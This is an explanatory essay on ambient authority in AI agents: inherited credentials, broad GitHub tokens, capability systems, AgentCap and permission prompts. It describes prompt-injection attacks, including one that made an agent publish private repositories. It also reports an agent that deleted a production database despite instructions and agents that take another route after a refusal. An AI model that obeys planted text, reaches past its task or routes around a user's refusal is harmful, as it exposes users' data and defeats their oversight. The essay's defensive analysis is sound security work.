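# Ambient authority in AI agents: access that users do not see, and how it can be overseen

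## How AI agents come to hold access that nobody knowingly granted

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, which are programs that read files, run commands, search the web, send messages or change records in an outside service. A person gives the agent a task in ordinary language. The model receives a list of available tools and writes a request to use one. A surrounding program, the host, carries out the request and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. Each request acts on real files and accounts, so it needs access, which usually comes from whoever started the agent. As a result, most agents can do far more than their current task requires.

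Computer security researchers call much of this surplus ambient authority. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper gives the example of a program on a Unix-like operating system, which opens a file by calling open() with the file's name. The program presents no key and does not state for whom or for what purpose it wants the file. The operating system opens the file if the user account running the program may read it. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door simply opens for the right person. Access is ambient when a program can use a resource by naming it, because of who is running the program and not because anyone granted access for that request.

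The arrangement is tolerable for a text editor, which could open its user's tax returns but in practice opens the file the user clicks on. An agent itself chooses which files to open, based partly on text it has just read.

### The vocabulary of access

A principal is a person, program or agent that receives access and whose actions can be attributed to it. A permission allows one operation on one resource, such as writing to a given code repository. A credential is a password, key, token or login session that lets its holder use permissions. A scope is the set of permissions that a token carries.

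*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses a wider term, effective authority, for everything an agent can cause to happen, directly or through any credential or tool within its reach. Effective authority can be much larger than a list of the agent's permissions suggests. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a development agent that runs in a closed-off container but is allowed to start the automated pipeline that tests and releases a company's software. The pipeline runs with production credentials, so deploying software to customers is within the agent's effective authority, even though nobody gave it permission to do that.

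Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the access its present job needs. Miller and colleagues split it into two requirements. Access should cover as few resources as possible, and it should be granted to as small a unit as possible, ideally one running program. Conventional systems fail the second requirement because they attach to each file a list of the accounts that may use it. Somebody has to keep those lists current, which is practical for a stable set of people but impractical for programs that start and stop all day. The lists therefore name user accounts, and every program a person starts runs with that person's access.

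Agents also separate roles that one login used to combine. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) arranges the principals in layers: the human user, the organization that deploys the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the services that carry out operations. The person who requests a task, the model that chooses an action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. A service that checks only the credential cannot determine whether the user wanted the action. This makes possible what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that someone manipulates into misusing its authority.

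### The routes by which access arrives

The simplest way an agent comes to hold such access is by running under the user's own account. A coding agent on a laptop usually runs as an ordinary program, so the operating system lets it do whatever the user may do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission for some of this. Anthropic explains that in manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before its file tools read anything outside the project folder. But a built-in set of read-only shell commands, including one that prints a file's contents, runs without a prompt and has broader read access than the file tools. Anthropic also warns that a shell command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can, because the folder boundary triggers a prompt rather than blocking access.

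Users can add a real barrier by turning on a sandbox, a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, it confines writing to the working folder by default but allows reading anywhere on the computer except certain denied directories. It applies only to shell commands and the processes they start. The University of Vermont's guide for its own users, *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, lists assuming that the sandbox restricts everything as the most common mistake. Coding agents do not have to work this way. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's agent, Codex, ships with network access off and a sandbox that typically limits it to the current workspace.

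An agent that runs under a user's account gets access to the user's files and also to environment variables, which are named values that a program passes on to the programs it starts. Developers often keep keys in them. For example, people who run Claude Code through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting models, put Amazon cloud keys into the agent's settings so that it can reach its model. According to *Using Bedrock with Claude Code?*, by the security company Imperva, those keys may then pass to every shell command, tool server and other process that the agent starts, and if their scope is broad, they give access to the user's whole Amazon cloud account. The operating system does not record that the user supplied the keys only for reaching the model. Goel describes the same inheritance in agents that run in the cloud, where the agent's container may hold credential files, a connection to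 internal services, and keys in environment variables.

An agent can gain access to a user's accounts without being given a password or key if it uses a browser that is already logged in. When a person logs in to a website, the site stores a small piece of data in the browser, which the browser sends with later requests to prove the login. An agent using that browser can therefore open the user's mailbox or payroll system as the user, and the site may have no way to tell the two apart. The same problem arises with agents that control a whole screen. Anthropic notes that Claude's computer use runs on the user's actual desktop rather than in an isolated environment, and that it asks for permission for each application, but the prompt does not list the accounts open inside that application.

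To reach outside services without a browser, agents mostly use tokens, and here the trouble is the size of the units in which services hand out access. GitHub, the largest host of software code, groups permissions into scopes for outside applications that connect through OAuth, a common standard for granting such access. In GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* a short note states that these scopes cannot restrict access to source code to reading. An application that only needs to look at private code must therefore ask for the right to change it. (GitHub recommends that developers build a newer type of application with finer permissions, but that is the developer's choice and not the user's.)

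Many agents reach outside services through tool servers, which are programs that offer the agent operations on a service. Most of these servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) recounts that the protocol became the de facto standard within little more than a year. A tool server registers its tools with the host, and the model chooses among them by reading their descriptions. The server often holds its own credential, and Parkinson and colleagues point out that it can use the full scope of that credential, whatever the agent's user intended. That scope can even exceed the user's own rights. In one of Goel's scenarios, a company runs an assistant on company-wide credentials, and an employee without access to a certain repository asks the assistant to fetch its contents. The assistant complies, and no software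 flaw is involved.

Credentials are also stored in files. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* lists one option as saving a token in a plain text file that the version-control program Git can read before every request. In the instructions for its tool server, GitHub suggests storing the token in an environment variable or a settings file named .env, but notes that some applications, such as the code editor Windsurf, require users to write it directly into a configuration file. An agent with read access to the disk can read these files, so its effective authority includes any keys the user has left there, whether for the current project or another. File permissions offer little protection because they block other accounts, while the agent runs under the user's own account.

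Finally, agents pass their access on to other agents. For a large task, an agent may start sub-agents, which are separate model sessions that each do part of the work. According to Anthropic, sub-agents in Claude Code inherit the main conversation's tools, including those from tool servers, except for what two filters remove. One filter removes a short list of tools that mostly manage the session, such as the tool for asking the user a question. The other removes some built-in tools from sub-agents that run in the background. Neither filter depends on what the sub-agent's task requires, though some ready-made sub-agents are more limited (the one that searches code cannot edit it) and users can restrict the sub-agents they define. Anthropic also says that Claude Code starts a sub-agent without a permission prompt but checks the sub-agent's tool calls against the user's rules as it runs. Codex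 sub-agents also inherit the current sandbox policy, according to OpenAI. This inheritance does not enlarge the total authority, but it increases the number of sessions that hold it, and each session reads its own material.

### One repository, about 40 tools

Parkinson and colleagues give an example of an agent with far more access than its task requires. A developer asks a coding assistant to summarize the open issues (bug reports and requests) of one GitHub repository. The task requires only two read-only tools on that repository. But the developer has connected the assistant through GitHub's own tool server and authenticated with a "classic" personal access token with the "repo" scope. The assistant can therefore use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository that the developer can reach.

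They formally define effective authority as a set of pairs, each consisting of an operation and a resource. In their example, a developer works with 50 repositories. If each of the assistant's 40 tools worked on every repository, the assistant would hold 2,000 tool-repository pairs for a task that needs two. The true number is lower because some tools do not act on repositories, but the order of magnitude is about right.

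The developer did nothing unusual. GitHub instructs anyone who wants to work with repositories from the command line to select "repo". The tool server's setup instructions advise granting only the necessary permissions, and "repo" is the first of the minimum scopes they list.

GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens, which have more than 50 separate permissions. The user can set each permission to no access, read, or read and write, and can limit the token to chosen repositories. A token that could only read the one repository would have been enough for the summary. But GitHub still lists tasks that fine-grained tokens cannot do, including contributing to a public repository as a non-member, working as an outside collaborator, and reaching several organizations with one token. A freelancer with two clients therefore has a sound reason to keep using a classic token. A token that fits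 one task may also be too narrow for the next, as when the developer asks the assistant to repair a failing build and the token is read-only.

GitHub has also reduced the number of tools its tool server shows the model. GitHub (2025) gave the example of someone who uses only two tools, one for reading files and one for reading proposed code changes, but had to switch on two groups containing 27 tools to get them. GitHub therefore added a setting that selects tools one by one. Since January 2026, the server has also checked a classic token's scopes when it starts and hidden the tools that the token cannot use (GitHub, 2026). With a broad token, the model can still see many tools that its task does not require. With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool, and GitHub refuses requests that the token does not permit.

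Shortening the list of tools limits what the model can request through that server, but it does not narrow the token's permissions. If the assistant can also run shell commands and read the environment variable that holds the token, it can contact GitHub directly and do anything the token allows.

### Three ways access stays out of sight

The developer in this example owns the account, created the token and connected the server, but probably could not list what the assistant can do. A latent permission is one that an agent holds but that its user did not knowingly grant, has forgotten or does not understand. These three cases have different causes.

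Some access is never shown to users, so they have no chance to object to it. A tool server can receive cloud keys through an environment variable without a dialog appearing. A company's IT department can set up an assistant with a shared credential, and the employees who use it see only a text box.

Users saw other access once and then forgot about it. When GitHub introduced fine-grained tokens, it described the classic ones as "allowed to live forever", with the "repo" scope giving access to all of the user's private repositories indefinitely. GitHub now deletes tokens that nobody has used for a year, but an agent that reads issues every Monday keeps its token active, along with the token's write access. Permission prompts can also create lasting access. Claude Code users can approve an action once or create a standing rule, which allows the action from then on without asking again. When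 they approve a network host for sandboxed commands, that approval also holds for the future. GitHub sensibly recommends that users regularly review the applications they have authorized, but this only helps if they remember to do it.

In the third case, the user saw the access but could not interpret it. GitHub's authorization form lists the scopes that an application requests. A reader would take "repo" to mean repositories, but GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* explains that it also covers managing an organization's projects, invitations, team memberships and webhooks (automatic messages to an outside address when something changes). Few people who choose "repo" so that an assistant can read bug reports probably mean to let it change who belongs to a team.

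Users can be unaware of the same permission for more than one reason, and fixing one may leave the others. A complete list of permissions at setup would reveal a shared credential, but users would forget it as they do any other dialog. An expiry date limits how long forgotten access lasts, but doesn't help a user who misread the permission's scope on the first day.

### Why unused access matters

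Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. It works because the model receives its user's request, the tool descriptions and the fetched documents all as text. Shen and colleagues observe that MCP does not enforce a boundary between instructions and data, and a model cannot reliably tell retrieved data from commands. Surapani and colleagues treat the attack as a problem of access more than of language, because untrusted content gains the authority of the human user. The issue summary is an easy target because anyone can file an issue in a public repository. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of such an attack, in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

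Unused access adds to what an injected instruction can do in an attack. If the token could have read only the one public repository, there would have been nothing private to publish. Unused access also matters without an attack, because a model can misread a request or use a more powerful tool than the job needs. In 4 of 10 runs of a small experiment, Goel saw an agent use the shell for work that its file tools could have done.

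People favor four responses to this problem. The first and oldest, which comes from computer security, is to remove ambient authority, so that an agent can access only what someone has given it for the task. The second, which most coding agents started with, is to leave the access in place but have the agent ask its user before it does anything risky. The third is to have a second model judge each action and block the ones that look unsafe, which some developers now do because users tire of answering the agent's requests. The fourth is to show people what their agents can access, what the agents have used and how to withdraw that access.

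## The case for removing ambient authority

The case against ambient authority starts from the rule of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends this rule mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. The rule also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege.

Few people in computer security dispute the rule, but a minority, the capability school, argues that conventional systems cannot follow it, however carefully administrators set permissions. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a programmers' blog, traces the school's central idea, the capability, to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. The school wants programs to reach files and services only through such references, so that a resource's name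 alone gives a program no access to it.

### Hardy's compiler

The school's best-known argument is Hardy's story about lost billing records in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true because he changed some inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers started it by typing "RUN (SYSX)FORT" and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The company's engineers had also altered the compiler to collect statistics on which programming language features people used, which it wrote to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler its own right, called a home files license, to write to any file in its home directory.

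SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the company's billing information. One customer learned the name and typed (SYSX)BILL as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. Because the compiler had a home files license, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

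Every identity check in this story was correct. The program making the request was the compiler, and the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The customer did not, but the operating system did not need to check the customer's permissions because the compiler's were enough.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but that directory did not exist under that name when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse the name BILL, but somebody would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file was added. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers added the license for an unrelated purpose. To notice the problem, they would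 have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

A narrower license would not have been enough either. If the engineers had let the compiler write to STAT and nothing else in SYSX, which is as close to least privilege as a list of permissions can get, BILL would have been safe. But a customer could still have typed (SYSX)STAT and destroyed the statistics. Hardy points out that a solution without capabilities must protect STAT too. The compiler needs the right to write to STAT, but it cannot set that right aside while it writes a customer's debugging output.

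Hardy argues that the compiler "serves two masters". It has some authority from the customer who runs it and some from the engineers who installed it, but it cannot indicate which a request relies on. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between them. A request to open BILL on the customer's authority would then correctly fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

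With capabilities, the engineers would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output file. The compiler would write statistics through the first and debugging output through the second, and would never need a file name. A customer without access to BILL could not supply a capability for it, and typing the file's name would not give the compiler access.

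### Capabilities against access-control lists

Most operating systems instead attach a list of permitted accounts to each file, called an access-control list. The two methods can look like two ways of storing the same table, which has a row for each user or program and a column for each file. Each cell records what that user or program may do with that file. An access-control list is one column of the table, stored with the file, and a program's set of capabilities is one row, stored with the program.

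Miller and colleagues call the supposed equivalence of access-control lists and capabilities a myth. The table of permissions shows who may do what at one moment, but not how a program refers to a file or how the entries change. Under access-control lists, a program refers to a file by a name, which it receives separately from the right to use the file. At Tymshare, a customer supplied the name, the engineers granted the right, and the operating system combined them. A capability includes both the reference to a file and the right to use it, so anyone who points a program to a file must also supply that right.

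Access control lists and capabilities also differ in how a program shares its access. In every access-control-list system that Miller and colleagues knew of, a program that could change one entry in a file's list could generally edit the whole list. In a capability system, a program can give a helper one of its capabilities without sharing the rest. This matters for AI agents that start sub-agents, because today sub-agents often inherit most of the main agent's access.

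Saltzer and Schroeder, whose rule the capability school relies on, had reservations about capabilities. In their example, a user named Doe lets another user, Smith, read a file and then realizes that it contains confidential information. Doe cannot disable any copy of the capability that Smith has stored, and Smith can pass copies to others without Doe's knowledge. To find out who can now reach the file, Doe would have to search the entire system for copies, whereas an access-control list would show this at once. They concluded that designers should keep freely copied capabilities in the lowest layer of a system and usually put access-control lists on top.

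### Obtaining, narrowing and withdrawing a capability

A program can obtain a capability by creating a resource, receiving the capability when it starts, or receiving it later from a program that already has it. In the systems that Miller and colleagues defend, the sender also needs a capability to reach the recipient. This partly answers the worry about copying, because Smith's program cannot give anything to a third program if it has no connection to it. Someone who wants to confine an untrusted program can limit it to connections that do not lead outside.

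The holder of a capability can also pass on a weaker version of it, such as one that allows reading a file but not writing to it.

An owner who wants to be able to withdraw access later can hand over a go-between instead of the resource itself. In the example Miller and colleagues give, Alice wants to lend Bob access to Carol, which may be a file, a service or another program. Alice creates a forwarder, which passes every message it receives on to Carol, and a switch that controls the forwarder. She gives Bob the forwarder and keeps the switch. When she wants to end the loan, she uses the switch to disconnect the forwarder from Carol. Bob still has his capability, but it no longer gives him access to Carol. Anyone he passed it on to loses access at the same moment, and Alice does not need to know who they are.

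David Redell had proposed this method in 1974. Saltzer and Schroeder accepted that it made systematic withdrawal possible but thought it gave "only slight help" with controlling copies and finding out who has them. The USENIX Security conference rejected the later paper, as Miller (2003) told a mailing list in *Notice of New Thread*. Jerry Leichter praised it on a cryptography mailing list in 2015 but complained that it "cheats a bit", because it answers claims about what capabilities cannot do by extending the capability model.

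The complaint is partly right, because Alice must set up the forwarder before she lends the access. No one can take back a capability that she gave to Bob directly. Forwarders also work only where programs reach resources through messages that another program can relay. But programmers can build forwarders from ordinary parts in any system that meets this condition, and Miller and colleagues name several capability systems that do.

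### Capsicum

Capabilities also work inside a conventional operating system. *Capsicum* (2010), by Watson, Anderson and colleagues, describes adding them to FreeBSD, a free Unix-like system that has included them since version 9.0. FreeBSD's manual page *Capsicum(4)*, from January 2026, still documents them.

Capsicum builds on file descriptors. When a Unix program opens a file, it receives a number, the descriptor, which it uses for all later reading and writing. The program cannot forge a descriptor but can pass one to another program, so descriptors already resemble capabilities. But they are too powerful, since even a descriptor opened only for reading lets the program change the file's permission settings. Capsicum therefore wraps a descriptor in a list of the rights it grants, drawn from about 60 possible ones. A program that wraps it again can remove rights but not add any.

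A program gives up its ambient authority by making the system call cap_enter. After that, it cannot open files by name in the general file system and can use only the descriptors it holds or later receives. If it holds a descriptor for a directory, it can open files inside that directory but cannot use the descriptor to reach files outside it. Neither the program nor any program it starts can reverse the change.

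Watson and colleagues tried this on tcpdump, a program that captures and prints network traffic. It reads data from strangers and had a history of security flaws. Tcpdump opens what it needs at the start and then runs in a loop, so they inserted the call to cap_enter between these two stages, using two lines of code. They then inspected the program, found that it could still read what the user typed, and removed that right with a few more lines. The change also broke internet address lookups, because one of tcpdump's libraries opened a configuration file only at the first lookup, and by then tcpdump had lost the right to open it. They fixed this by handing the lookups to a separate program.

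How much work other programs took depended on how their programmers had built them. Chromium, the browser on which Google bases Chrome, needed only about 100 new lines in 4.3 million because its developers had already split it into separate processes. The compression program gzip needed 409 lines, which made it about 16% longer, and the first version used the wrong compression setting because the researchers had forgotten to pass that setting to the restricted part. The changes slowed gzip by only about 2.4 milliseconds per run. Watson and colleagues considered the difficulty for programmers the largest problem with Capsicum and similar approaches.

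Capsicum is better at narrowing access than at withdrawing it. *Call-return interface for file choosers*, a 2005 message to a GNOME desktop developers' mailing list, points out that nobody can revoke an ordinary Unix file descriptor unless the operating system provides something like a forwarder. Capsicum does not add one, but a program can shut down a restricted process it started, which ends all that process's access at once.

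The tcpdump approach suits programs whose needs are clear at the start, but an agent often learns which file it needs next by reading the previous one. Capsicum allows for this because an unrestricted program can send new capabilities to a restricted one while the restricted one runs. However, some person or program then has to choose which capabilities to send.

### Agents that act on names found in text

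An agent resembles Hardy's compiler, which received one file name from one customer, but an agent takes names from many more sources. It finds the names of files, repositories, web addresses and bank accounts in its user's request, web pages, emails, tool descriptions and messages from other agents. If its tools look up every such name using the user's credentials, whoever wrote the text containing the name can direct the user's access.

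If the agent had held only a capability to read the issues of one public repository, the attack on private repositories that Parkinson and colleagues cite would have failed, even though the agent would still have read the planted instruction. This protection appeals to people who expect models to remain easy to fool, mainly because it does not depend on the model recognizing the attack.

Capabilities are harder to confine when an agent runs on a language model, because the model handles everything as text. According to an old argument, capability systems cannot confine information. Miller and colleagues reply that most of these systems keep capabilities separate from data, so a program cannot write a capability into a file for someone else to read. They concede that the argument holds where capabilities can travel as ordinary data. If the host puts a secret access key into the text that the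 model reads, an injected instruction could make the model paste the key into a web form. A safer host would store the capabilities itself and show the model only labels such as "file 4", which are useless to anyone outside the session.

### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies the approach to agents that use MCP tool servers. Its system, AgentCap, places ordinary software between the agent and its tools. The model proposes a tool call and selects the call's purpose from a fixed list. A policy engine then checks the request against the developer's rules. If the request passes, the engine issues a signed token that specifies the agent, session, action, resource, purpose, expiry time and maximum number of calls. A gateway checks the token again before forwarding the call to the tool server.

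A request for a token must meet seven conditions. The tool must be in the developer's catalog, and the stated purpose must be on the tool's list. The agent must already hold any prerequisite tokens, hold none that the rules forbid in combination with the new one, have a high enough trust score, and not be locked out for earlier misbehavior. Sensitive details, such as the recipient of a payment, must not come solely from untrusted text. In the paper's sample policy for a bank, the agent must obtain a token for reading the balance before it can get one for sending money, which lasts 30 seconds and covers a single payment.

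An agent can pass a copy of a token to a sub-agent in the same session. The copy cannot last longer or allow more calls than the original, and each handover reduces the number of further handovers allowed. But the action and the resource stay the same, so an agent cannot turn a token for a folder into a token for one file in it, which Capsicum's directory descriptors would allow. Tokens do not work in unrelated sessions, and revoking a token also disables its copies.

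The system also withdraws access automatically. By default, each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8 and loses 30% of its current score whenever the system refuses a request or flags an action as abnormal. After two such events it loses the right to write, and after three it loses all access. The sample bank policy requires a score of 0.8 for payments, and under the published formula an agent needs 79 normal actions to regain that score after one refusal. One mistaken refusal could therefore stop an agent from paying bills for a long time.

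Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao first tested the parts of the system in five small scenarios. In one, the task required four of eight permissions. AgentCap issued only those four, while an agent with ambient authority held all eight, and every legitimate action still went through. In another, injected text led the agent to attempt three malicious calls. AgentCap blocked all three, and ambient authority blocked none. A simpler system that limited only the lifetime of tokens and the number of calls let eight calls through before the allowance ran out. AgentCap also rejected nine attempts to enlarge delegated access or reuse it in another session, and both attempts to combine permissions that the rules kept apart. The researchers designed these scenarios around their own mechanisms, so the results mostly confirm that the software works as designed.

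Two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, provide a harder test. Both give agents ordinary tasks and place hostile instructions in the material the agents read. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 with and without AgentCap.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | Attacks that succeeded with AgentCap | Drop in tasks completed when there was no attack |
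|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

These reductions are large and the downside is moderate, though each figure comes from a single run. AgentCap alone does not explain the zeros. Both models worked under the same rules on each benchmark, and some attacks on GPT-4o got past those rules, so GPT-5.4 must have avoided those attacks for some other reason. Some of the successful attacks only aimed to make the model write something, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Others used details that the rules did not protect, or text that they did not mark as untrusted.

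The drawbacks could well be greater in everyday use. The researchers wrote the AgentDojo rules after reading the descriptions of the tools and the user tasks, although they fixed the rules before running the tests. A developer of a general assistant has no list of everything its users will ask for. Even with a known set of tasks, the rules are easy to get wrong. When the researchers analyzed a customer-service policy with eight permissions, they found that no agent could obtain permission to delete a customer, because two of the rules for that permission contradicted each other.

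AgentCap also differs from what Hardy had in mind, because it still separates the name of a resource from the right to use it. The model names the resource in text, and the policy engine then decides whether to attach the right. To compensate, AgentCap has to check where sensitive details come from. A payment may go ahead if the recipient appears in the user's request, but AgentCap refuses it if the recipient appears only in a document the agent has read. This works well against a fraudulent account number planted in a transaction record, but less well when a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, because the recipient's name may appear only in the invoice. The developer must then either trust invoices, which attackers can forge, or block a payment the user wanted.

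### Misuse of access that an agent rightly holds

Capabilities limit what a confused agent can reach, but the agent can still misuse what it has. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies but "doesn't guarantee that deputies will never be confused". A program must also keep track of what each capability is for. They compare a program that doesn't to a person who has separate keys for separate purposes but tries all of them on every door.

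The compiler uses the right capability if it is programmed correctly. A programmer writes once that statistics go through one capability and debugging output through the other, and the compiler does this every time. An agent's model makes the choice again at each step, after reading text that may come from an attacker. For example, an assistant that answers customer complaints legitimately holds capabilities to read customer records and send email, because it needs both. Someone posing as a customer could persuade it by email to send another person's records to a stranger, even if it had no ambient authority.

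Advocates of capabilities usually respond by making the capabilities narrower. *Aligning Security and Usability* (Yee, 2004) proposed a "mail handle", which lets a program send mail to one particular address, just as a file descriptor lets it use one particular file. An assistant that held a mail handle for a customer and a capability for that customer's record could still write a foolish or rude reply, but it could not send the record to a stranger or look up anyone else. Forbidding risky combinations of access, as AgentCap does, is cruder and doesn't help when the task requires the combination.

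Smaller capabilities require more decisions, though, because the customer, record and address have to be chosen each time. If the model makes these choices, an attacker can influence them. If a person makes them, they may have to answer so many questions that the agent saves them little work.

### Access granted by the user's own choice

The school replies that people make many of these decisions anyway in the course of their work. In *The Structure of Authority*, Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005) argue that no one can work out in advance how much access is enough, because that becomes clear only when a person or a program makes a request. A fixed sandbox is therefore bound to grant too much access or too little. They think adding access piece by piece is no better, since the user then suffers "a torrent of annoying security dialog boxes". They want access to arrive with the request that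 creates the need for it.

Yee showed how this could work in an ordinary desktop program. When a user opens a document, the program usually displays a window for picking a file, receives the file's name, and opens it using its general access to the disk. Yee would have the operating system display the window instead. The program would start with access only to its own files and some scratch space, and when the user picked a document, the operating system would give the program a descriptor for that document alone. The user would see the same window, but picking a file would now also grant the program access to it. Dragging a file onto a program could work the same way, and picking a name from the system's address book could give the program a mail handle.

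Yee calls this security by designation and contrasts it with security by admonition, in which the system warns users or asks them to confirm. Users who pick a file know why the program needs it, because they have just asked the program to do something with it. They may not know why a program needs access when it makes the request on its own initiative. When designers are tempted to ask users whether an action is acceptable, Yee advises them to find out how the user specified the action and attach the permission to that step. Watson and colleagues likewise found capabilities most valuable in windowing systems, where a file dialog or a mouse drag can trigger the transfer of access.

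An agent could use the same design wherever its user selects a resource, such as by dragging a contract into a chat window or picking a repository from a menu. The selection would give the agent access to that resource alone. The developer who wanted a summary of open issues could have granted exactly the right access with one click, as long as the host controlled the menu and the agent had no other route to GitHub.

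But people mostly direct agents in words, often without knowing which files or services a task will involve. Someone who asks an agent to find out why a program crashes has not chosen any files, and would be annoyed to have to. Yee recognized a similar problem with search tools and disk utilities, which need access to the whole disk. He proposed letting users grant that access by installing such programs in a special folder. A user could similarly give an agent access to a project folder, but that would include everything in the folder, even any passwords.

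A written request can also name a resource clearly, as in "summarize the issues in this repository". For that to grant access safely, software other than the agent's model would have to identify the repository from the user's words before the agent reads anything a stranger has written. Several research groups are building systems that infer what a task needs in this way. Where designation is not feasible, Yee falls back on admonition, which means telling users what an action will do and, if necessary, asking them first.

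## The case for asking the user

Yee treats asking the user as a fallback. It usually means showing a permission prompt while the agent works, so that a person can allow or refuse a single action.

The main reason to ask the user is that the right answer varies from person to person. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a company policy that stops an agent from sending passport details to any website except those of recognized airlines. The policy would block a customer who books through a specialist travel service, yet it would still let the agent share the passport number of a customer who never wants that. The right answer can also change over time for the same person. Emailing a contract to a client may be a serious mistake on Thursday, before the lawyer has read it, but what the user wants on Friday. The user can tell these cases apart, but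 a rule based only on the tool call cannot, because the two calls could be identical.

Some people would want the agent to ask even if it could predict their answer. It acts through their accounts and under their names, and they are responsible for the results, so they think the decision should be theirs. Anthropic follows this principle when Claude works in a shared channel on Slack, a messaging service. According to Anthropic, before Claude starts using someone's connectors (links to outside services), it shows that person a prompt that no one else can see. A colleague's request in the same channel cannot use those connectors.

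Permission prompts also have a technical advantage over written instructions, which a model can misread or ignore. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) cites a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in one call, although its instructions explicitly prohibited destructive operations. When a user refuses a permission prompt, the host does not carry out the call, regardless of how the model interprets the refusal or what an injected instruction has told it. But this holds only if ordinary software decides when to ask. If the model decides, an attacker who misleads it can stop it from asking.

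### How a permission prompt works

When the model requests a tool call, the host checks it against the user's settings before carrying it out. Li and colleagues distinguish three outcomes: the host allows the call, denies it or asks the user. The outcome depends on the call, the current rules and the user's earlier answers.

Claude Code users pick a mode that sets how much the agent may do without asking, and they can add rules for particular tools. Anthropic explains that a rule denying a tool holds in every mode, even in bypassPermissions, which skips most prompts. For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings, though not every account has all of them. ChatGPT can ask before it reads or changes anything, ask only before changes, automatically approve low-risk actions, or automatically approve every action the app supports.

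A user's approval can cover more than the action on the screen. Anthropic's browser extension lets people allow a single action or all future actions on the same website. Michael and Roesner found that permission to use a folder in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, lasts only for the session. ChatGPT lets users approve the current action along with future low-risk actions on the same account.

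Standing rules save the most time, but they often cover every use of a tool. Li and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent answering a customer's question about a product. The agent asks to use a file-search tool to look up prices, and the user, tired of prompts, chooses "Always Allow". Later the agent uses the same tool to search the user's entire home directory, and no prompt appears. It then sends sensitive files it found there with an email tool that the user has also approved. Some hosts can limit a standing rule to one project, but while the agent works on that project, the tool can still search outside the project's folder.

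A host can also ask about a whole plan. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) report that since November 2025, users of the browser extension have been able to approve Claude's plan and let it work within that plan without further prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This may be because a plan shows what the steps are for, which is hard to see from a single command. But plans are less exact. A plan to "tidy up the customer list" does not show which records the agent will delete.

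A refusal stops only one tool call. The model usually receives notice of the refusal and may then ask for guidance, give up or try another route. If a user won't let an agent publish code through GitHub's tool server, the agent may try to publish it with a shell command instead. The user won't see a request for that command if a standing rule already allows it.

Refusing a prompt also leaves the agent's access in place. OpenAI notes that changing an app's permission setting in ChatGPT does not revoke the access the outside service has granted. The user has to disconnect the account to end that access. Prompts therefore limit how an agent uses its ambient authority without reducing that authority.

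### What official rules require

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves permission prompts to the host. *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's July 2026 version, recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. It also recommends that applications ask users to confirm sensitive operations and show them the data that a call would send to the tool server. None of this is required, and developers may design the interaction as they like.

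The overview of the previous version, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), sounds stricter. It states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". However, under the document's own definition, "must" is formally binding only when written in capitals, which it is not here. The document also states that the protocol cannot enforce this principle. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the differences between the two versions, does not mention consent to tool calls.

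The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the human oversight rule in the European Union's AI Act. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and the provider must help them stay aware that they may rely on it too much. The rule covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, so most coding agents and personal assistants probably fall outside it.

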